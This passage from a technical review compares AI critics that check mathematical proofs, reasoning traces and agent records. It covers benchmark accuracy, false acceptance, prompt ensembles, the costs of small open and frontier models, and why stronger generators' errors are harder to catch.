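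One false alarm can lead a critic to raise others later in the trace. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which presents a tool for inspecting reasoning traces, found that 44% of the tool's false positives were sound steps that it faulted for depending on an earlier step. In the worst samples, one wrongly flagged early statement led to a long run of flags.

A filter rejects fewer correct traces when the critic's false alarms come in runs than when the same number are scattered across many traces. The critic in the first section that rejects 63% of flawless hundred-step proofs makes its mistakes independently. If the same number of false alarms came in runs of ten, it would reject only about 10% of the proofs.

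### Flaws and fatal flaws

A critic could also grade each error by seriousness so that the filter can ignore minor ones. Wang and colleagues tried this on 1,920 traces that Nemotron-3-Super generated for the 30 AIME 2026 problems. Their jury was four open models: GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. Each juror read the trace alone and listed its defects. The jurors then debated the lists under a moderator that could not see the trace.

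The jurors rated each defect as neutral, minor, major or fatal. The scale is designed for choosing training data, so a defect is fatal if it introduces a false general rule, such as a wrong formula, that a model trained on the trace might apply to other problems. An arithmetic slip in a single step is only major, even if it makes the answer wrong.

One trace shows how the ratings work. The problem is to find the smallest set of integers with a certain property. Early on, the model writes that the set can't contain consecutive numbers, then corrects this in the next step to three consecutive numbers. The jury called that error minor. Later the model gives an argument that a matching is unique but considers only swaps of two elements. The conclusion is right, but the jury called the gap in the argument major. The trace then stops mid-sentence, before reaching an answer. The jury called this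 fatal, although an unfinished solution teaches no false rule.

Nemotron-3-Super's final answer was correct in 80% of the traces. The jury found an average of 0.99 defects per trace in these, including 0.17 fatal ones, and 4.86 per trace in the other traces, including 2.31 fatal ones. The most common kind of defect, at 27% of the total, was extended reasoning from a false premise that the model never corrected.

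These results also show how the jury would perform as a filter that rejects any trace with a defect rated minor or worse:

| | Jury accepts | Jury rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1,031 | 505 | 1,536 |
| Wrong answer | 12 | 372 | 384 |
| Total | 1,043 | 877 | 1,920 |

The critic rejects 97% of wrong answers, but also 33% of correct ones (505 answers). Keeping only the answers it accepts would raise the share that are correct from 80% to almost 99%. Some of the 505 rejections may be justified, since a correct answer can rest on bad reasoning.

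The catch rate probably overstates how well the jury finds reasoning errors. Of the 3,384 defects the jury listed, 254 were truncated or incomplete solutions, and a simple program can often detect a missing answer. These cases could make up a large share of the 384 wrong traces. The test also covers only one generator and 30 problems.

Rejecting only traces with a fatal defect would keep more of the correct answers but miss more of the wrong ones. The jury found fatal defects in 338 traces, so even if all of those had wrong answers, the catch rate could not exceed 88%.

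Nobody has checked the severity ratings against human judgement. Wang and colleagues tested indirectly whether the jury's comments are useful by having Nemotron-3-Super retry the problems from the 877 flagged traces. It answered 71.2% correctly when given only the locations of the defects, and 76.2% when also given the explanations and ratings. Some explanations included the corrected value, so the difference doesn't show that the ratings are accurate.

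### Records of agents at work

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. A record of its work mixes reasoning with actions and their results, and can be much longer than a mathematics trace. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied how well models find the critical error in the record of a failed attempt, which they define as the earliest step that, if corrected, would have let the agent succeed.

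Most errors in these records are not critical. Three annotators found 381 errors in 50 failed records, about 7.6 per record. Of the 331 noncritical errors, the agent later repaired 62%, while 31% persisted to the end and 7% lay dormant, as when an agent counted four search results as two but never used the number. A critic that stops at the first mistake it finds will often attribute the failure to one that the agent later fixed.

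The average accuracy of seven recent models fell as the records got longer. The table shows how often three of these models identified the exact critical step in five sets of records.

| Set of records | Average steps | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, algorithm-generated | 9 | 46.8% | 46.8% | 28.6% |
| GAIA (questions that need research) | 29 | 30.6% | 34.7% | 20.4% |
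| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 29 | 52.5% | 45.3% | 41.5% |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 60 | 19.0% | 10.0% | 11.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 120 | 17.4% | 17.4% | 10.5% |

Length explains only part of the pattern. GAIA and τ²-Bench records are equally long, yet Gemini's accuracy differs by 22 points between them. A random guess is also less likely to be an exact match in a long record, with a chance of about 11% for nine steps and 0.8% for 120. Gemini's 17.4% on SWE-Bench Pro is therefore a larger multiple of chance than its 46.8% on the shortest records. Human annotators also agreed less on SWE-Bench Pro (0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on τ²-Bench (0.91), so its labels are less certain.

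A critic that names the right step about one time in six is still of limited use to someone debugging a 120-step record. The ranking of models also changes with the task. GPT-5.4 was the best single critic in the DeltaBench and Hard2Verify comparisons by Wang and colleagues, but its average accuracy on agent records was the lowest of the seven models. A developer who wants to filter agent records therefore can't choose a critic by its scores on mathematics.

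## Choosing between a small open critic and a frontier critic

Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, paid about 16 cents a proof to grade olympiad solutions with Claude Opus 4.7, and about a sixth of a cent with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Two other studies seem to disagree about whether a frontier critic is worth the extra money. Pandit and colleagues found in October 2025 that all but a few open critics trailed the best closed ones. Six months later, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, concluded that effective proof checking doesn't require a frontier model.

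### Small critics on Hard2Verify

Hard2Verify, the benchmark by Pandit and colleagues, contains 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to 80 recent olympiad problems. Experts spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps. A step counts as wrong if it contains an error, builds on an earlier error or lacks a needed justification. Only 42 of the 200 solutions are correct throughout.

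The team tested 29 critics and process reward models. The table shows percentages for six of them, with rates for whole solutions in the last two columns.

| Critic | Balanced accuracy, steps | Balanced accuracy, solutions | Correct solutions accepted | Flawed solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5 | 89.7 | 85.7 | 93.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 75.2 | 83.9 | 90.5 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.3 | 77.6 | 97.6 | 57.6 |
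| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (process reward model) | 55.8 | 66.8 | 55.6 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.2 | 58.9 | 97.6 | 20.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 48.8 | 55.7 | 81.0 | 30.4 |

Weak critics mostly fail by accepting flawed work, as we saw with GPT-4.1 in the section on testing critics. GPT-4.1 accepted 126 of the 158 flawed solutions, while GPT-5 accepted 10. The pattern is even clearer for single steps. The prompted critics caught between 10% and 79% of faulty steps, but they all accepted at least 84% of correct ones.

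Many of the errors critics accept are gaps in an argument. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved a claim for a single input and then treated it as true in general. The annotators marked the step as wrong, but Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, accepted it without mentioning the gap.

The 72-billion-parameter process reward model rejects almost half of the correct solutions. It accepts 90% of correct steps, but a solution has about nine steps and one low score is enough to reject it. Its balanced F1 for locating the first error is 37.3 on Hard2Verify, compared with 78.3 on ProcessBench. Hard2Verify has harder problems and stronger generators, and it penalises missing justifications. A process reward model typically learns whether a step could lead to the right final answer, which is a poor guide to whether a proof is complete. The score of Llama-3.3-70B, a prompted critic, fell further,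 from 58.0 on ProcessBench to 2.5 on Hard2Verify, where it located the first error in only 2 of the 158 flawed solutions.

### Longer checks and self-checks

Critics scored higher when they reasoned for longer. When Pandit and colleagues raised reasoning effort from low to high, balanced F1 for steps rose from 59.7 to 70.9 for gpt-oss-20b and from 61.5 to 74.6 for gpt-oss-120b. GPT-5 improved by about 12% of its starting score.

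Taking a majority vote over several short checks barely changed the score. The team sampled 32 low-effort verdicts from gpt-oss-20b for each solution and voted over 4 to 16 of them. They argue that checking a proof is sequential work, so one careful reading is better than many hurried ones. The voting rule may also matter, because a majority vote will usually miss an error that the critic misses in 70% of its readings.

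The three generators also checked their own solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but 85.1% of those in GPT-5's, and it caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in either of the other generators'. This may not be bias towards its own solutions, because GPT-5 also caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's. A later section discusses why some models' errors are harder to catch.

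On most problems, each model judged more of its steps correctly than it had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as a sign that verifying is easier than solving, and that a critic may not need to be as strong as the generator. But this test is easy to pass, because a critic that accepts every step is right about exactly the steps that are correct, and so scores the same as the generator. To score higher, a critic only has to flag more faulty steps than correct ones.

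### Small critics on human-graded proofs

Naik and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with the open models gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.5-122B. The critics judged model-written proofs from the olympiad-level collections IMO-GradingBench, ProofArena and ProofBench, without seeing a reference solution or marking scheme. In the two collections with marks from 0 to 7, only a proof with full marks counted as correct.

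Balanced accuracy, averaged over three prompts, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at low reasoning effort. The small models scored lower than the frontier models almost entirely because they accepted more flawed proofs, which the paper calls false negatives. On average, their false acceptance rate was 13.3 percentage points higher, while the share of correct proofs they rejected differed by only 1.1 points. These differences amount to a gap of only six or seven points in balanced accuracy.

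The small models were also less consistent. Each critic judged every proof three times, and the rate at which all three verdicts matched was up to 25% lower for small models. Qwen3.5-35B's three verdicts matched on 76.8% of ProofBench proofs. On the rest, only one of the three pairs of verdicts agreed, because each verdict was yes or no. Overall, any two of its verdicts agreed about 85% of the time.

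Reading the critiques of flawed proofs that had passed revealed two common failures:

- **The critic repeats the flawed step.** One proof combined two inequalities in an invalid way. gpt-oss-120b restated the combination and approved it. The equivalent for the tank problem in the first section would be to confirm that 12 + 4 = 16 without asking whether the leak should be added.
- **The critic silently mends the proof.** Another proof left out part of a case analysis. gpt-oss-120b invented the missing justification and accepted the result. For the tank, a solution might jump from "180 litres to go" to "22.5 minutes". A critic that works out the net rate itself may not notice that the solution never did.

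A critic that silently repairs a flawed step instead of flagging it does less harm when only the final answer matters, since the answer may well be right. It does more harm in a proof, where the missing step may be the hard part.

To test whether small models can detect such errors, Naik and colleagues had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, search for better prompts. It found 12, aimed at different faults such as false lemmas, unjustified claims and invalid inferences. One makes use of the critic's habit of repairing proofs by telling it to repair the proof and reject it if any repair was necessary. Out of 140 flawed proofs, gpt-oss-120b found the real error in 137 with at least one of the 12 prompts. With the strictest single prompt, it found the error in 108.

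The team concluded that small models already have much of the necessary ability. However, the search used the same 140 proofs, and GPT-5 Mini wrote the error descriptions, of which the team checked 15. As with coverage in the first section, one of 12 attempts contains the right objection, but a user doesn't know which one. Some of the prompts rejected up to 37% of correct proofs, so rejecting a proof on any single objection would discard far too many correct ones.

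### How much the prompt matters

GIMO, one of the three original prompts, demands a strict step-by-step evaluation and lowered the balanced accuracy of GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort by 27.3 points. The prompt brought false acceptance close to zero for most models, so the loss came from rejecting correct proofs. If GPT-5.2 caught at least as many flawed proofs as before, its true acceptance rate must have fallen by about 55 points or more. Naik and colleagues suggest that judging one step at a time can make a critic miss a later part of the proof that resolves an apparent problem.

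Prompts that ask for equivalent information can give different results. Pandit and colleagues located the first error either by asking for the first wrong step directly or by asking for a verdict on every step and taking the first "no". Asking about every step raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's balanced F1 from 52.5 to 62.8 but lowered Seed-OSS-36B's from 45.2 to 33.6. Stronger models tended to benefit more, but no single prompt was best for every model.

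*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found similar effects when models gave marks instead of yes-or-no verdicts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with human marks, changing the grading template raised Qwen3.5-27B from 0.30 to 0.41, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash only from 0.64 to 0.66. A developer who compares two critics using the same prompt may therefore be measuring which model the prompt suits better.

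### The 12-call ensemble

Naik and colleagues then searched for a set of prompts that would both accept correct proofs and catch flawed ones. The best set uses 12 calls to the same model. Five use a general grading prompt, and seven use specialised prompts to check, for example, whether each theorem's conditions hold or whether the proof establishes exactly what the problem asked. The ensemble accepts a proof if at least 8 of the 12 calls accept it.

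A threshold of eight helps when the critic is about equally likely to accept or reject a flawed proof. If each call independently has a 50% chance of accepting the proof, at least eight will accept it only 19% of the time. But if each call has an 80% chance, at least eight will accept it 93% of the time, which is worse than the 80% rate for a single call. Using different prompts can help because a call prompted to check for a specific flaw may catch it even if most other calls miss it.

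In the team's comparisons, using the best single prompt 12 times gave lower balanced accuracy and consistency than the ensemble of varied prompts, even when the team chose the most favourable threshold afterwards. Merging all the instructions into one long prompt did about as well as an ordinary prompt.

On ProofBench, the ensemble raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, slightly above the frontier models. It also raised the share of cases where its three verdicts matched from 76.8% to 92.0%. The model improved even though the search had tuned the prompts only on gpt-oss-120b.

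The small critics matched some frontier critics at catching errors, but not all. On IMO-GradingBench, gpt-oss-120b with the ensemble accepted 14% of flawed proofs, the same share as Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort. GPT-5.2 at high effort accepted 5%. The ensemble's result may slightly overstate how well it catches errors, because the prompt search used 200 proofs from that benchmark.

### Size, reasoning and model generation

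"Small" and "frontier" combine several differences that a developer can choose separately. Some pairs of models on Hard2Verify help to separate them.

| Main difference | Models | Balanced accuracy, solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B | 77.6 and 67.9 |
| Size | gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | 83.9 and 83.9 |
| Generation and reasoning training | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B | 63.4 and 74.6 |
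| Reasoning training, with size favouring the weaker critic | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B | 61.1 and 77.6 |

Within a family, larger models were not reliably better at judging whole solutions. Size helped more in judging single steps, where gpt-oss-120b beat gpt-oss-20b by three points and Qwen3-235B beat Qwen3-8B by seven. Reasoning models did much better than older instruction-following models, including OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1. These comparisons don't show how much of that gap comes from reasoning training rather than other improvements between generations.

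Critics also differ in strictness, which has little to do with size. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) describes a method for changing a critic's strictness by adjusting its internal activations. With this adjustment, Qwen3-8B scored 72.3 on ProcessBench, slightly above the unadjusted Qwen3-14B's 71.6.

The two main studies largely agree when compared on similar models. The worst open critics on Hard2Verify are older models without reasoning training, which Naik and colleagues didn't test. Both studies tested gpt-oss-120b. On Hard2Verify, its balanced accuracy for whole solutions was 5.8 points below GPT-5's, and its catch rate was 13.9 points lower. Those gaps are close to the average gaps Naik and colleagues found between small and frontier models.

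Some of the remaining gap comes from reasoning effort. Naik and colleagues didn't run the open models at high effort in their main comparison. When they did so in a test on 400 proofs, the models became more accurate and more consistent. An ensemble of 12 calls without high effort still beat a single high-effort call in most cases, but for gpt-oss-120b it did not improve balanced accuracy. A developer using that model therefore has reason to try a single high-effort call before the ensemble.

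### Critics from 2026

Later results show that an open critic can come close to the best closed one, but small open critics usually don't. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested critics on 888 model-written proofs that experts had checked in full. Most of the proofs were for undergraduate and doctoral-exam problems. The table gives the results in percent.

| Critic | Weights | Correct proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced accuracy |
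|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | Closed | 78.9 | 73.3 | 76.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 82.5 | 66.9 | 74.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Open | 78.1 | 70.6 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Open | 91.5 | 55.2 | 73.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 94.0 | 49.0 | 71.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 96.4 | 37.9 | 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 95.2 | 38.7 | 67.0 |

GPT-5.5 leads gpt-oss-120b by only nine points in balanced accuracy, but it accepts 27% of flawed proofs, while gpt-oss-120b accepts 61%. If 40% of a generator's proofs were correct, filtering with GPT-5.5 would raise that share to 66%, compared with 51% for gpt-oss-120b.

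A high price doesn't guarantee strictness either. Claude Opus 4.8 caught about as few flawed proofs as gpt-oss-120b. GPT-5.5, by contrast, was too strict. It rejected 95 valid proofs in the error analysis, and in 94 of those cases it treated something harmless, such as a conventional omission, as a serious error.

These rates are probably lower than critics would achieve on ordinary proofs, because the team deliberately kept plausible proofs on which another open model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, gave inconsistent verdicts. The paper also prints identical rates for gpt-oss-120b and Intern-S2-Preview-35B, possibly a copying error, so the gpt-oss-120b figures need some caution. gpt-oss-120b is also far behind on a stricter score, which counts a rejection only if the critique agrees with the experts' explanation. By that measure it caught 32.0% of flawed proofs, compared with 55.1% for GPT-5.5 and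 55.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

A critic's ability to solve problems appears to help mainly with catching errors. Across 11 models tested on 31 doctoral-level problems, those that wrote more correct proofs also tended to catch more flawed ones (rank correlation 0.78), but they tended to accept fewer correct proofs (correlation −0.49). A developer without test data could use solving ability as a rough guide to a critic's catch rate, but not to its overall quality as a filter.

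On Hard2Verify, Wang and colleagues found a wider gap between open and closed critics. The open models' step-level balanced F1 was roughly 50 to 70, compared with 83.9 for GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 and missed more than a third of the faulty steps. Pandit and colleagues had measured 74.6 for gpt-oss-120b, an older open model, so the gap may depend partly on prompts and settings.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) compares several newer closed models on agent records, using the same checking system. Each model judged whether agents had met 2,586 criteria. GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly passed 21 criteria and wrongly failed 44, at a total cost of $298. Claude Opus 5 wrongly passed 60 and wrongly failed 39, for $270. Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly passed 48 and wrongly failed 96, for $149, so it would let through fewer failures than Opus 5 but reject more good work.

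### When a reference solution is available

Giving critics a reference solution changes the comparison, because they no longer have to work out the correct argument themselves. Grayzel gave critics a correct solution with each of 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench and counted a mark of 6 or 7 as a pass. gpt-oss-120b agreed with the human pass-or-fail decision on 87.5% of proofs in its first run and 85.1% on average over four runs. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed on 85.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 84.0%, in one run each. A critic that marked every proof as a fail would have agreed on 71.5%.

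With a reference, gpt-oss-120b also accepted no more flawed proofs than Opus 4.7. The published scores imply that in its first run it passed 20 of the 143 proofs that human graders had failed, while Opus 4.7 passed 25. The sample is too small to show that gpt-oss-120b is better. Gemma-4-31B, another cheap open model, still tended to mark too generously. It agreed with the human graders on only 79.5% of proofs in its first run, measurably less than either frontier critic. Grayzel does not claim that the result holds without a reference.

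Ospanov and colleagues inserted errors into 48 solutions and also found that references usually help. Without a reference or marking scheme, no model's agreement with human marks exceeded 0.53, compared with 0.76 between two experts. With both, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 0.64 and Gemini 3 Pro reached 0.45. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B did worse with the extra material because they often invented content instead of following the reference. Since some small models can't use a reference well, the developer should test the critic with and without one.

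### Costs and reasons for each choice

The table uses the prices that Grayzel paid in May 2026. The costs for 12 calls are simple multiples.

| Critic | Cost per proof | Cost per 100,000 proofs |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, one call | $0.0016 | $160 |
| gpt-oss-120b, 12 calls | $0.019 | $1,900 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one call | $0.0035 | $350 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro at default effort, one call | $0.035 | $3,500 |
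| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 12 calls | $0.042 | $4,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one call | $0.162 | $16,200 |

Calling a small open critic 12 times uses up much of the saving over a single call to a frontier critic. The 12-call ensemble on gpt-oss-120b costs an eighth as much as one call to Opus 4.7, but more than half as much as one call to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Twelve calls to DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost more than one call to Gemini. These comparisons are approximate because the prompts included reference solutions and gpt-oss-120b ran at its highest effort. Naik and colleagues used neither, so their calls would probably be cheaper.

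A small open critic makes most sense when there are many traces to check and reference solutions exist, or when the developer has enough labelled examples to tune the prompts. The developer can also keep the same weights throughout a project, whereas a company may change or withdraw a closed model. This advantage depends on how the model is run. Grayzel used outside hosts that varied from call to call, and the agreement between a single cheap critic and human graders varied by about two points between runs. A developer can also train a critic, as Kong and colleagues did with a 35-billion-parameter model and expert annotations. Their critic outperformed GPT-5.5 on 94 held-out proofs.

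A frontier critic is the safer first choice when no reference exists, when the proofs go beyond competition mathematics, or when most of the generator's solutions are wrong. In that last case, each extra percentage point of false acceptance lets through many flawed solutions. The frontier critic should still have a high measured catch rate, which would favour GPT-5.5 over Opus 4.8 on advanced proofs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, comes close to GPT-5.5 on those proofs, but it is not small.

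For small jobs, the price of the critic hardly matters. Checking 500 proofs would cost about $81 with Opus 4.7 and $10 with 12 calls per proof to gpt-oss-120b. Experts took an average of 90 minutes to grade one Hard2Verify solution, so labelling even a few dozen proofs to tune the cheaper critic would cost far more than the $71 saved by using it.

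## Why the mistakes of stronger solvers are harder to catch

A critic's catch rate also depends on which model wrote the solutions. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The team tested GPT-4o and 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters, each as both generator and critic. They used 2,347 problems in mathematics, 1,196 in general knowledge and 901 in ordinary-language reasoning, drawn from 12 benchmarks.

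Each model wrote 64 solutions to each problem. The share that reached the right answer measured how well the model could solve that problem, and the average share across models measured how easy the problem was. The critics then judged, without an answer key, eight of each model's solutions, half correct and half wrong where possible.

### Hard problems and false rejections

Critics accepted fewer correct solutions as problems got harder, while their catch rates showed no consistent trend. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the acceptance rate fell because critics often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so they reject a correct solution when their own is wrong.

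In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob then moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the chance that the bags end up with the same contents. After Alice's move, Bob's bag holds six balls, two of them the same colour, and he must return one of those two, so the answer is 2/6, or 1/3. A small generator got this right, but GPT-4o, as critic, rejected the solution. It objected that Bob must return the exact ball Alice moved and gave the answer as 1/5, although that reasoning leads to 1/6.

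To see how common this is, the team had GPT-4.1-mini read GPT-4o's critiques. On the hard problems, it found a mistake in the critic's own solution in 39.1% of the false rejections. Such mistakes are therefore a major cause, but GPT-4.1-mini found none in the other 61%.

Some of the false rejections are also debatable. In one reasoning problem, the premises include that platypuses are mammals, and the solver must decide whether it follows that they are reptiles. The answer in the key is "uncertain", because the premises don't rule out a mammal being a reptile. Qwen2.5-72B's answer was "no", and it rejected a solution that matched the key.

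On hard multiple-choice questions, a critic that solves the question first can do worse than a coin toss. Suppose a question has three options and the critic always picks a wrong one. It rejects every correct solution and accepts a wrong solution whenever the generator picked the same wrong option, which happens half the time if the generator's wrong answers are evenly spread. Its balanced accuracy is (0 + 0.5) / 2 = 25%.

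A developer can estimate which problems are hard without an answer key. Zhou and colleagues drew eight solutions per problem from a 3-billion-parameter model and measured how much the final answers disagreed. If a share pⱼ of the K samples gives answer j, the difficulty score is

−Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log K.

The score is 0 when all eight answers agree and 1 when all eight differ. If five answers to the tank problem are 22.5 minutes and three are 11.25 minutes, the score is 0.32. Critics' acceptance of correct solutions followed the same trend with this score as with the true solving rates.

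### Strong generators and missed errors

The team measured catch rates only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, and weighted generators equally on each problem, to make the comparison fair. Catch rates fell as generators became stronger, in all three subject areas and for nearly every critic. Acceptance of correct solutions was already high and rose slightly.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall to the kind of mistake each generator makes. Weak generators often contradict themselves. When asked for the probability that two random picks from the first six primes have an even sum, Llama-3.1-8B correctly noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd. It then counted that case as even and concluded that the sum is always even. The critic caught the error. A strong generator is more likely to make one early mistake, such as leaving out a case, and to reason consistently from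 there. In the tank solution in the first section, for example, steps 4 and 5 follow from step 3, so a critic that only checks whether the steps agree with one another will accept the solution.

GPT-4.1-mini also checked 98,782 wrong solutions for surface errors: contradictions, basic slips in arithmetic or mathematical facts, and missing final answers. These errors became rarer as the generators got stronger, which fits the explanation but doesn't show how much of the fall in catch rates it accounts for.

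Self-checking may be another cause, because a model that checks its work removes the errors that are easiest to find and leaves the harder ones for the critic. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait". These phrases appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of those from the DeepSeek-R1 family, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

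A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a generator's first drafts contain 100 wrong solutions, half with obvious errors that any check catches 90% of the time and half with subtle errors that it catches 10% of the time. A critic reading these drafts would catch 50 of the 100. If the generator first checks its own drafts at the same rates and fixes what it finds, 5 obvious and 45 subtle errors remain. The critic now catches 9 of those 50, or 18%, although it is no worse at checking than before. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) describes the same selection effect when a solution passes through several checks in a row. This effect probably explains less of the result from Zhou and colleagues, because they ran Qwen3 as a generator without its longer thinking mode.

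The drop from 68% to 17% is also partly due to the choice of models in this example. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer, and Lu and colleagues found that filtering helps less when the generator's and critic's solutions are more similar. The fall across nearly all critics is therefore better evidence than the drop for this one pair.

Faulty answer keys could contribute too. When the key is wrong, a strong generator's correct solution is marked wrong, and a critic that accepts it appears to have missed an error. But for this to explain the whole drop, at least three quarters of Qwen3-32B's "wrong" solutions would have to be correct.

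### Whether newer critics have the same weakness

The main experiment used critics from 2024 and early 2025, none of which reasoned at length before giving a verdict. Zhou and colleagues repeated parts of it with other critics and prompts:

- **Reasoning critics.** Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode still caught fewer errors from stronger generators, though the fall looks milder. Unlike the other critics, they caught more errors on easier problems.
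- **A larger critic.** Qwen3-235B, without extended reasoning, showed both trends in mathematics.
- **Other prompts.** Both trends also held when Qwen2.5-72B had to solve the problem first, and when it had to check the solution step by step.

No one appears to have repeated the full experiment with critics from 2026. On Hard2Verify, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both worst at catching Gemini's errors, so newer critics' performance still depends on which model generated the solution. But three generators are too few to separate the effect of strength from that of other differences between them.

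### How much the critic's own ability helps

Averaged over all problems, models that solved more problems were also better critics. This relationship was most consistent on medium-difficulty problems, where solving ability and balanced accuracy had a correlation above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off. The table gives approximate figures for three pairs of critics.

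| How often models solve the problems | Critics | Critics' own solving rates | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B | 40% and 60% | 70% for both |
| 40–50% | A weaker model and Qwen3-32B | 50% and 80% | 70% and 75% |
| 90–100% | Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B | Nearly 100% for both | About 10 points apart |

Zhou and colleagues suggest that even the best critic solves too few hard problems to judge solutions to them reliably. On the easiest problems, both critics can find the answer, so they differ in whether they notice a subtle mistake in somebody else's reasoning. On medium problems, the benefit in this example is steady but small, with 30 more points of solving ability adding about five points of balanced accuracy.

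Balanced accuracy combines a critic's mistakes on correct solutions with its mistakes on wrong ones. Lu and colleagues measured the two separately for 21 models on nine benchmarks. Better solvers accepted more wrong solutions from themselves and from other models in their family, but slightly fewer from other families. Upgrading the generator and the critic together within one family may therefore lower the share of errors caught. Han cites a test by Tsui in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors, yet caught the same errors when the solution came from outside.

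### Pairing a weak generator with a strong critic

If weak generators' errors are easier to catch, filtering should help them more. Zhou and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o as the critic on 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, which models solved 70–80% of the time on average. Before filtering, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. Among the solutions GPT-4o accepted, the gap was 2.5 points.

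This is one of the better cases. Across all the problems in a subject area, filtering usually closed 30–50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger generator.

Filtering would somewhat narrow the accuracy gap between a weaker and a stronger generator even if the critic caught both generators' errors equally well, because the weaker one has more wrong solutions to remove. Suppose two generators are right 65% and 75% of the time, and a critic accepts 95% of the correct solutions and catches 60% of the wrong ones from each. After filtering, 82% and 88% of their solutions are correct, so the gap falls from ten points to about six. The difference in catch rates contributes to the narrowing beyond that.

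Using the expensive model as critic can also cost less than using it as generator. On the same 181 problems, GPT-4o alone was 95.2% accurate and wrote 482 tokens per problem. When Qwen3-4B wrote the solutions and GPT-4o filtered them, accuracy was 95.4% and GPT-4o wrote 193 tokens. But Qwen3-4B was already 93.8% accurate without a critic, and the 193 tokens can't include the solutions GPT-4o had to read, since those averaged 551 tokens.

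Zhou and colleagues also tested when a cheaper critic could replace GPT-4o. Qwen2.5-7B raised accuracy about as much as GPT-4o on very easy problems, on very hard ones, and with strong generators. In most of those cases, however, neither critic raised accuracy by more than about ten points. Qwen2.5-7B is therefore a good substitute mainly where filtering helps little, and a developer might do better there to skip the critic.

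A small labelled test can help choose which generator to pair with a critic. One study used half of the problems to measure a critic's balanced accuracy on solutions from three sizes of Gemma2 generator, then picked the size whose solutions the critic judged most accurately. With Qwen3-32B as critic, this was the 2-billion-parameter generator on easy problems, the 9-billion one on medium problems and the 27-billion one on hard problems. Those were also the most cost-effective choices on the other half of the problems.

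### Unit tests show the same pattern

Unit tests accept a larger share of wrong programs when the generator is stronger, even though fluent arguments can't affect their results. HumanEval is a set of short Python tasks with a few tests each, and HumanEval+ adds many more tests for the same tasks. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, used the original tests as the verifier and the larger set as the ground truth. Across 17 generators, the false acceptance rate ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, and its rank correlation with generator accuracy was 0.97. Iyengar also found a correlation of 0.95 across ten generators on MBPP+, another set of Python tasks, and the same ordering of three generators on competition problems.

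Most wrong programs that pass their tests fail only on inputs the tests don't cover. In one task, a program has to return the positive numbers in a list. One generated solution also turned each number into an integer, and it passed because the original tests contained only integers. Weak generators make mistakes like this too, but many of their other programs probably fail on ordinary inputs, so even a few tests catch them.

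GPT-4o's 31% false acceptance rate may also partly reflect which tasks it fails. The rate is calculated only from wrong programs, so tasks that GPT-4o always solves don't contribute to it. The remaining tasks are fewer and may have worse tests.

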